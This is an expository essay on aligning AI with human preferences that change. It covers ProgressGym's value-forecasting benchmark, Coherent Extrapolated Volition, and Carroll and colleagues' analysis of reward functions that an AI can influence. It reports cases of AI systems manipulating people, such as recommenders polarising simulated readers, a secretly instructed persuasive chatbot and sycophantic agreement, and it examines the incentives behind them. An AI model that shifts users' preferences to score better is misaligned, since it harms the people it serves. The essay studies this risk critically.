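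The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other texts dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on that century's texts, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. To measure a model's values, the researchers asked it roughly 5,000 questions and condensed the answers into 19 numbers, for such things as honesty, loyalty to one's group and view of the world. One question asks whether a student who has missed a graded assignment should accept this or invent a family tragedy.

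In the "following" task, an assistant learns from the choices of the 13th-century model, then the 14th-century model, and so on. After each step, the benchmark compares the assistant's 19 numbers with those of the century it has just learned from. A perfect total score is 8. The "predicting" task also compares the assistant with later centuries and gives extra credit for resembling them, with a perfect total score of 45. Another task lets the assistant influence the simulated people in return.

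Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of algorithm. One realigns the assistant at every step to the latest century's choices. The other predicts a coming century's choices from past ones and trains the assistant on those predictions.

### Extrapolating by differences

Suppose support for some policy was 40, 46 and 52 percent in three surveys ten years apart. The simplest forecast for the next survey is persistence, which assumes no further change and predicts 52. A straight line assumes that the latest change will repeat:

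next value = 52 + (52 − 46) = 58

A curve assumes that the change from one survey to the next grows or shrinks steadily. Here both changes were 6 points, so the curve also predicts 58 percent. If the third survey had found 54 percent, the changes would have been 6 and 8 points. The line would then predict 62 percent and the curve 64.

The ProgressGym paper numbers these methods in two incompatible ways. Its main text defines extrapolation of order M by setting the Mth difference to zero, so order 1 is persistence, which repeats the latest observation, and order 2 is a straight line. A theorem in the appendix fits a polynomial of degree M to the last M + 1 observations, so order 1 is a straight line and order 2 is a curve. The appendix definition is probably the intended one, because under the main text's definition, order 1 would train the assistant on the latest choices, as realignment does.

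Extrapolation magnifies errors in the data. A straight line through the last two surveys predicts that the next result will be twice the latest one minus the one before it. If each survey has a typical random error of 2 points, the forecast has a typical error of 2 × √5, or about 4.5 points, even when the true trend is perfectly straight. For a forecast two surveys ahead, the typical error is about 7.2 points.

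ProgressGym records each choice between two answers as +1 or −1, so extrapolation can have a large effect. Suppose one century's model chose the second answer, −1, and the next century's chose the first, +1. Extending a straight line through these values gives +3 for the following century and +5 for the one after. The algorithm then puts five copies of that comparison into the training data, but only one copy of a comparison on which every century agreed. If the two models differed only by chance, the assistant's training gives the most weight to a change in preferences that never happened.

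The table shows the scores, where higher is better. At each step, training could start from the previous century's assistant or from the original one.

| Method | Training starts from | Following, reinforcement learning | Following, DPO | Predicting, reinforcement learning | Predicting, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realign to latest data | Previous assistant | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Realign to latest data | Original assistant | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
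| Order 1, one century ahead | Previous assistant | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Order 1, one century ahead | Original assistant | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Order 2, two centuries ahead | Previous assistant | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Order 2, two centuries ahead | Original assistant | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

No method was best throughout. With reinforcement learning, second-order extrapolation scored best on both tasks. With DPO, realigning to the latest data, which involves no prediction about later centuries, scored best on both tasks and had the highest scores in the table. First-order extrapolation did worst in two of the eight comparisons with the other methods under the same conditions and fell between them in the other six.

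Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". Some of the low scores with reinforcement learning came from training that damaged the assistant's ability to follow instructions, which has little to do with forecasting. The second-order method also forecast two centuries ahead while the first-order method forecast one, so the table can't show whether the order or the distance caused the difference in results.

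The historical models are a bigger problem. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect how values changed. Each one started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and another language model had put the old texts into modern English. When prompted about God and the king, the 13th-century model produced "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval subject. On some groups of values, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the answers would also be similar if the models had not learned the values of their centuries. In that case, realignment would look good at prediction because an assistant that matched one century would match the next.

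*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies the danger that ProgressGym was meant to reduce, in which AI systems and their users confirm each other's views until those views stop changing. It found that the range of concepts in real chatbot conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions, and it treats this as partial support for the hypothesis. This finding makes the need to forecast values more pressing, but it doesn't improve the forecasts.

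### Change and moral progress

A forecast of people's values could be wrong because the trend reverses. In ProgressGym's texts, for example, the prominence of religion peaked in the 16th century, around the Reformation, and later fell steeply. Someone extrapolating from the earlier rise would have predicted even more religious writing as the Enlightenment approached. Extrapolation also can't produce new ideas, because it only adjusts people's answers to existing questions. Qiu and colleagues accept this, and note that new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress.

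A correct forecast can still be a bad basis for action. In the surveys from Bangladesh described earlier, the share of people who called army rule very or fairly good rose from 7 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018. A straight line through those results reaches 71 percent in 2040. Even if that forecast is correct, it is not a reason for an assistant in Bangladesh to start recommending army rule today.

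ProgressGym says it makes no assumption about which direction is progress, but its prediction task rewards an assistant for resembling later centuries, which in effect treats later values as better. That is plausible for slavery, but the example doesn't show that later values are better in general. People who call abolition progress do so because slavery was cruel and unjust, and they would still think so if opinion had moved the other way. A developer who follows only the trends that look like improvements is already using some standard to choose them, and needs to justify that standard separately.

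The cause of a change in opinion can still be evidence of whether the new view is better. If people change their minds after learning new facts and hearing the best arguments on each side, their new view deserves some extra weight. If opinion moves because of fear or propaganda, the new view deserves less. Cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place, gives no evidence either way, since a view doesn't become mistaken when the people who held it die. Fitting a straight line to survey results doesn't show which of these causes produced the trend.

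### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a machine far more capable than any human should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. This standard doesn't depend on where opinion is actually heading.

His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and giving him the empty box would not help him. Correcting a factual mistake like this is easy. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve is dangerous. His real reason is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred became the person he hopes to be,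 he would be horrified by the wish, so the machine should leave it out.

Yudkowsky names three things that should make the machine more cautious. Spread means it can't predict what a person would come to want. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as with someone who will want a banana only if they don't get one. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. Across a population, the machine should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

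The machine should also need much less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it calculates that people in the distant future will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The machine should keep options open where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet.

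This proposal handles the Bangladeshi example better than a trend line does, because it predicts what people would think of army rule if they were better informed, instead of what they will think in 2040. It also has serious problems.

Most of its conclusions cannot be tested. Someone can open the boxes and see whether Fred changes his mind, but nobody can verify a claim about what he would want after a thousand years of reflection. A model could predict all of Fred's ordinary choices correctly and still be badly mistaken about what he would want then.

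The result also depends on what counts as improvement. One adviser might send Fred to study logic and another might send him to church, each expecting him to come back wiser. Yudkowsky proposes using the person's own wishes about how to develop. But those wishes come from the person's present views, so the extrapolation would be different for someone who wants never to doubt their faith than for someone who wants to question everything. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different end points.

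People's wishes might not converge even if everyone had perfect information. The machine would then do very little, which is safer than guessing but wouldn't resolve the disputes people most need settled.

Finally, a machine that follows an extrapolated wish puts its own judgment in place of the person's. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says his most painful memories are of other people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. His 2004 essay says a person helping a friend shouldn't do anything the friend wouldn't readily agree to after hearing it explained. He thought a superintelligent machine might need different rules, and planned for it to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. But that safeguard relies on the same extrapolation, which might be wrong. The rule for human helpers seems right for current AI systems, since their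 predictions about individuals are often worse than a guess based on the average.

Yudkowsky presented the idea as unfinished and wrote that he might scrap it within a year. It is more useful as a description of what people might hope for from an ideal adviser than as a specification anyone could build from.

### Preparing options or overriding wishes

People can use a forecast to prepare for a change without acting as if it had already happened. Suppose 1,000 users of a shopping agent want to approve every payment, and the company correctly forecasts that 700 of them will stop wanting this within a year. The company could build a setting that turns approvals off and offer it to each user once the agent has gone a few months without mistakes. The 300 who still want approvals would lose a few seconds declining the offer. If the company turned approvals off today, it would go against the wishes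 of all 1,000, including the 700 who would later have agreed. Even a year from now, it would have to ask users to find out which 300 still want approvals.

Preparing an option also requires less accuracy. Suppose a school with movable walls costs 5 percent more to build, while rebuilding an ordinary school later would cost 40 percent of the original price. The movable walls are worth it if the chance that people will want a different layout is above 5/40, or one in eight. The city only needs to know whether people are reasonably likely to want a different layout in 2050, not which one they will want.

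If an assistant predicts that someone will regret a decision, it has a good reason to warn them. When someone plans to sell their house, for example, the assistant can explain why it expects them to regret it, show them the figures and suggest waiting a week. The person can then choose with that information in front of them, and the assistant learns whether its prediction was right. If they understand the warning and still want to sell, the assistant should help them do it.

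The case for acting on a forecast of what people will want is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse and the people it affects can't be asked. Flooding a valley to make a reservoir, for example, affects the children who will use it in 2080. Even then, a forecast is a better reason to leave the valley unflooded until the water is needed than to flood it now because people will probably stop caring about the view.

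Forecasts can also show developers where to collect new data. Kim and Lee suggest that survey designers could drop questions whose answers a model predicts well, and use the time for questions whose answers it predicts badly or predicts will change. A developer could do the same with a preference model. For example, if the model predicts that people will soon want agents to handle larger payments alone, the developer can ask about payments every month and about answer length once a year.

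## Deciding which preferences to serve when the AI can change them

An AI system that people use every day can change their preferences, but updating and forecasting both treat such changes as something the developer only measures or predicts. Suppose a music service has a subscriber, Nadia, who likes obscure jazz, and it finds an album she enjoys only 4 times in 10. If it plays her popular ballads for a few months, she gets used to them, and it can then please her 9 times in 10. A preference model retrained on her latest choices will also predict them better, because ballads are easier to get right. The developer's usual measures will show higher satisfaction and an up-to-date model, but not that Nadia has lost a taste she cared about.

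This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Training that rewards satisfaction over many months rewards anything that raises it, including changing what Nadia likes. An objective creates an influence incentive when changing people's preferences is the best way to score well on it.

Influence isn't always harmful. A teacher who gets a pupil to enjoy reading has changed the pupil's preferences, and most people are glad of it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that even measuring a preference can change it. For example, people view the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Since a developer can't avoid all influence, somebody has to decide whether the AI should serve the preferences a person had before the influence or the ones they have after it.

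### A decision process in which the person changes

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

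- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible states of the person, θ, including anything that affects how they judge events
- the actions open to the AI, a
- a rule that gives the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the current s, θ and a
- a separate reward function, R_θ, for each state of the person

Because the fourth part includes θ, an action can change the person as well as the world. The fifth part makes it possible to ask how one version of a person would score an action the AI takes while the person is a different version. In practice, θ mixes preferences with moods and beliefs, since current reward-learning methods can't cleanly separate them.

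In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. Doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

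Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. Showing him the theories scores -100 at the first step and +100 at every later step.

| Steps | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, converting Bob gives the higher total. Ordinary Bob would still want the AI never to do it, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want the AI always to do it. No policy is best for both, and the process doesn't determine which Bob should decide.

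### Lock-in and retraining

An obvious remedy is to score every outcome by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts as his ordinary self, the AI will leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects the data, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifts back to his ordinary self by chance, the AI will convert him again, because the recorded preferences still favour it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wants at the outset. If the patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

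Periodically retraining the AI on what people want now helps only if their preferences have had some chance to change since the last retraining. Suppose the developer retrains every six months, and the AI has spent those six months keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist. Bob will then tell the developer that he wants more conspiracy theories. The new data will be accurate, and the new model will continue as before.

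Serving a person's initial preferences can also change them into someone who dislikes the result. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that. Ignoring later preferences therefore doesn't remove the AI's incentive to change them.

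### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose scores should count.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when the person scores each step as they are at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
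| Final reward | The highest total when the person at the end scores every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so successful manipulation looks good |
| Initial reward | The highest total when the person at the start scores every step | Later changes of mind can't raise the score | Causes lock-in, and can push people into lives they come to hate |
| Natural-shifts reward | The highest total when the scores come from the person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Allows for growth without crediting the AI's influence | Gives no credit for improvements the AI helps bring about, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
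| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward that leaves preferences to develop as they would without the AI | Prevents influence altogether | Rules out welcome influence, and may leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The best score for the current step only | The AI gains nothing from future changes | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
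| Privileged reward | The highest total according to one version of the person that the designer considers right | The wisest version should decide | Someone has to choose that version, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable version of the person likes at least as much as inaction | No version of the person loses | Often permits nothing except inaction |

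Training a recommender on clicks over a long period roughly resembles using real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings roughly resembles using final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more, is a privileged reward.

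In Bob's case, real-time reward and final reward both favour converting him. Final reward does so even if there is only one step, because Bob scores the conversion at 100 once he has been converted. Initial reward and myopic reward favour leaving Bob unconverted, but if he has already been converted, they favour keeping him that way. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives, and ParetoUD, leave Bob alone.

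That doesn't settle the choice in favor of the last three, because the same numbers also describe a quite different case. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would accept the nudge but object to converting Bob. A rule based only on the scores and how actions change them has to treat the two cases alike. To tell them apart, a developer needs other information, such as whether Diana asked for a trainer.

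### Letting every version of the person object

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters "UD" stand for "unambiguously desirable", which means that a policy must satisfy

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction

for every θ that the person could reach. "Pareto" adds that no other policy passing this test may be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

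The rule does allow some influence. Suppose a tutoring program can get a pupil to enjoy algebra. The pupil as she is now scores the lessons at 5, the pupil who enjoys algebra scores them at 20, and both score inaction at 0, so the program may go ahead. But if a third version of her, who has come to care only about the violin, would score the lessons at −1, the program must do nothing. This holds however unlikely the third version is, and even if the lessons could never produce her, because a version counts as reachable if any policy open to the AI has some chance of producing it. A system that can affect people in more ways therefore generally has to satisfy more versions of them.

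These cases are hard because different versions of the person disagree, and ParetoUD gives each version a veto. In four of the paper's five worked examples, it permits only inaction or the default. In the fifth, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and actually drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because every reachable version of him prefers it to inaction. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. Frightening someone into a healthier habit is at least questionable, but the rule doesn't account for this because the scores leave out how the AI got its result.

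The rule also needs a definition of inaction. Inaction is easy to define for an app that can stay silent, but a recommender has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why the planning horizon doesn't solve it

Converting Bob brings no net benefit within two steps, so a developer might stop the AI from planning further ahead. Short plans leave the AI less time to influence people slowly and to collect the benefits. But some influence brings immediate benefits. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will always choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

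Longer horizons bring back the first problem. Suppose a person has only two possible versions and can't return to the first after leaving it. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the average real-time reward after the change is higher in the long run than the best average without it, then changing the person is the best policy for any long enough horizon. This is because the loss happens once, while the gain recurs at every step. If a change loses a million points and then adds one extra point per step, the gains make up for the loss after a million steps.

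No single cut-off for how far ahead the AI plans is safe either. In one of the paper's examples, influence is worthwhile for the AI only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. In another, influence is worthwhile for every odd number of steps and no even number. Real systems are unlikely to behave so strangely, but a recommender can influence people in several ways at once. Making it plan further ahead might remove its incentive to show clickbait but create an incentive to make people dependent on it.

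### Parfit and Pettigrew on changing selves

Derek's case is adapted from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the original, a man wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, and this desire didn't depend on his still having it later. Now he is older and no longer has it. Most people think the old desire gives him no reason to start writing poems. But many of them also think he should save for a retirement whose pleasures he doesn't yet care about. If future desires count because they are his, it is hard to see why past ones, which are just as much his, should count for nothing.

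In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman of the 19th century expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will do this automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, because he considers his ideals essential to who he is. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. Treating the two as different people would explain that feeling, but it would also mean that one man had signed away another man's property.

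The philosopher Richard Pettigrew looks for a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person facing such a decision should use a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value:

U(x) = w₁ × U_past(x) + w₂ × U_present(x) + w₃ × U_future(x)

This has the same form as Harsanyi's sum over different people. Suppose a violinist is thinking of leaving her orchestra for an office job. Her past self values staying at 10 and leaving at 0. Her present self values them at 5 and 6, and the self she expects to become values them at 2 and 8. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, staying scores 5.1 and leaving scores 5.4, so she should leave. If the past self had a weight of 0.3 and the future self 0.2, staying would win by 5.9 to 4.6. The decision is still hard, but the method shows her that it depends on how much weight she gives her past and future selves.

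One objection is that somebody who can create future selves can rig the average. In Bob's case, if each version of him scores every step, leaving him alone comes out ahead only when ordinary Bob has more than about 65 percent of the weight. If the weights depend on how long each self lasts, an AI that converts Bob early gives the converted Bob nearly all the weight. A defender of the proposal can reply that the weights should be fixed before the AI acts, and that a self produced by means the person would have rejected should get little or no weight. This prevents the rigging, but someone still has to judge which means are acceptable, and in Bob's case that judgment determines the answer before any averaging begins.

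The average also needs a common scale for the different selves. If ordinary Bob learned that his −100 wasn't enough to protect him, he could report −10,000, and the converted Bob could respond with 10,000. Carroll and colleagues see no natural end to this escalation.

### Simulations of feedback between people and AI

These arguments show what an AI would gain by changing people, but not how strong the effect is in practice. Much of the evidence comes from simulations. In 2023 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans trained a recommender on simulated readers of political news. It learned to polarise them with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and other colleagues penalised a recommender for moving users away from the preferences they would otherwise have developed. It stopped manipulating them and still kept them engaged.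 Simulated users change according to rules that researchers wrote or fitted, so these experiments show that training can find and exploit opportunities to manipulate users, but not how often those opportunities arise with real users.

ProgressGym, the benchmark built on nine centuries of text, has a task in which an AI and simulated people influence each other. The AI learns from a language model that stands in for one century's people, and the researchers then train that model further on the AI's answers as they move it towards the next century. The score is higher when the simulated people resemble the real later centuries. Realigning the AI to the latest choices scored 38.6 with reinforcement learning and 36.7 with DPO. With DPO, a first-order forecast scored 36.5 and a second-order forecast 39.0. Neither forecasting method could finish the task with reinforcement learning. The two best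 scores are too close to show which method is better. Qiu and colleagues list no score for simulated people without an AI, so the results don't show whether any of these assistants kept people from changing as they otherwise would have.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* has a mathematical model of the feedback. One AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same quantity. In each round every user makes a new measurement and shows the AI their overall belief. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, though it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means as much trust as in oneself. The group is certain to miss the truth if

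(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows or shrinks each time it passes from the AI to all the users and back. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the borrowed confidence dies out and new measurements outweigh it. With both at 0.2, the factor is 4, so borrowed confidence quadruples on every round trip while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. A large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people may trust a summary of millions less than the opinion of a few friends. The theorem is also about facts rather than preferences, which have no right answer, though people could double-count shared opinions in the same way.

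The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no other source of news.

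The paper's finding that real conversations narrowed around new model versions comes from a year of data on 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through another website. On the main measure, which covers moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, the finding held for all three version changes the researchers could test. Over the whole year, though, the range of these concepts narrowed in conversations with GPT-4 and widened in those with GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. A new version might also narrow conversations for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as refusing more requests. The paper calls this early-stage evidence.

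### Experiments with people in 2026

Experiments that assign people to an AI at random give better evidence of influence. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others read a fixed text that the same three models helped produce. Those who had talked to an AI then gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to obligations to others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On the next task, which participants did without the AI, the difference was close to zero.

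A temporary shift in someone's preferences can still affect a decision made during the conversation. It can also get into training data. If a developer asks for people's preferences straight after a chat, the model will learn the shifted values as if they were lasting.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings, arguing for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed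 in moral terms hardly changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

Both changes were towards the middle of the scale, but noisy ratings also tend to move that way when people repeat them. The neutral condition is a weak check on this because it averaged high and low ratings together, so any such drift would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Still, only 47 people came back after two weeks, and the low ratings came from just 26, so a larger repeat study would be useful.

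In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people analyzed, 70.1 percent of those assigned to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those assigned to a human.

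Most of that gap came from people who talked to a human and then became more willing to choose one. Before the conversation, about 68 percent of the AI group and 62 percent of the human group already preferred an AI. Afterward, that share had risen by only about 2 points in the AI group but fallen by about 17 in the human group. People in the human group had found their partners less judgmental than they expected, but no more supportive. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so it can't fully separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of talking to a human. A service that always offers an AI first might have the same result without making anyone fonder of AI, because people would never have the conversation with a human that would have changed their minds.

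In a longer trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Shi and colleagues found that preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. The trial had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so it can only compare kinds of use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related effect from a three-week, 12-session study in which some participants talked to an AI that tended to agree with them.

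None of these experiments tests the full feedback loop, which would require retraining an AI on the preferences it had changed, giving it back to the same people, and seeing whether the change grew.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A comparison group is the most informative safeguard. A company picks some users at random, gives them no AI or an earlier version of it, and measures everyone's preferences at the start and end of a year. Suppose the share of people happy to let an agent spend money without asking rises from 30 to 50 percent among those who have the agent and from 30 to 38 percent in the comparison group. Then 8 points of the rise would have happened anyway, and the agent accounts for the other 12. The company can treat the 8 points as ordinary drift and update its model to match. Before updating for the other 12 points, it should find out whether people learned that the agent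 was reliable or just got tired of its requests for approval.

Detecting small effects requires large groups. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.4 requires 100 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. If 30 percent drop out, the company has to recruit nearly 2,300 per group to end up with 1,600. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) names drop-out as a practical problem of long trials. Observational studies of whole populations avoid this problem but can't establish causes. The comparison group in a trial also has to go without something useful, and its members may still read AI-written text or hear the AI's opinions from friends. The result also doesn't show which individual users the AI has changed.

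An assistant can keep dated records of a person's earlier wishes and the reasons for them. If Nadia once wrote that she wanted to keep exploring jazz, the music service can show her this after six months of ballads and ask whether she still wants to. She can only notice a gradual change if she has something to compare it with. However, the records reduce privacy and can pressure people to stay consistent. The assistant should therefore use them to ask what the person wants now, and follow the answer even if it differs from the record.

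Consent to influence would separate Diana's case from Bob's. Before the training starts, the app can ask Diana whether she wants nudges even when she says she is too tired. It has to ask first, because Bob, once converted, would also agree to more conspiracy theories. Consent should cover one change and expire after a few months. But an app can word its question to get a yes, and people can't always imagine how a change will feel. People also can't consent to influence they don't notice. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment didn't find the persuasive chatbot more convincing than the neutral one, and Rahman and colleagues found that people's opinions of the AI didn't predict whose values had shifted. For users' consent to mean much, a company would first have to measure its product's effects and tell users about them, and some companies will be reluctant to do that.

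People also need a right to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refused forever, it would be in the position of the Russian nobleman's wife, but if it obeyed at once, the first request would be pointless. A reasonable default is a delay that Alice chooses in advance, perhaps half an hour for a burger and a week for reopening a gambling account. After the delay, the assistant does what she wants at that point. The drawback is that some people will break commitments they would have been better off keeping.

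The right is of little use if the user no longer sees the alternatives. After Nadia has moved to ballads, the music service could still reserve one song in ten for jazz. If she now enjoys 90 percent of the ballads and 40 percent of the jazz, the share of songs she enjoys falls from 90 to 85 percent, but she gets regular chances to go back, and the service finds out whether she wants to.
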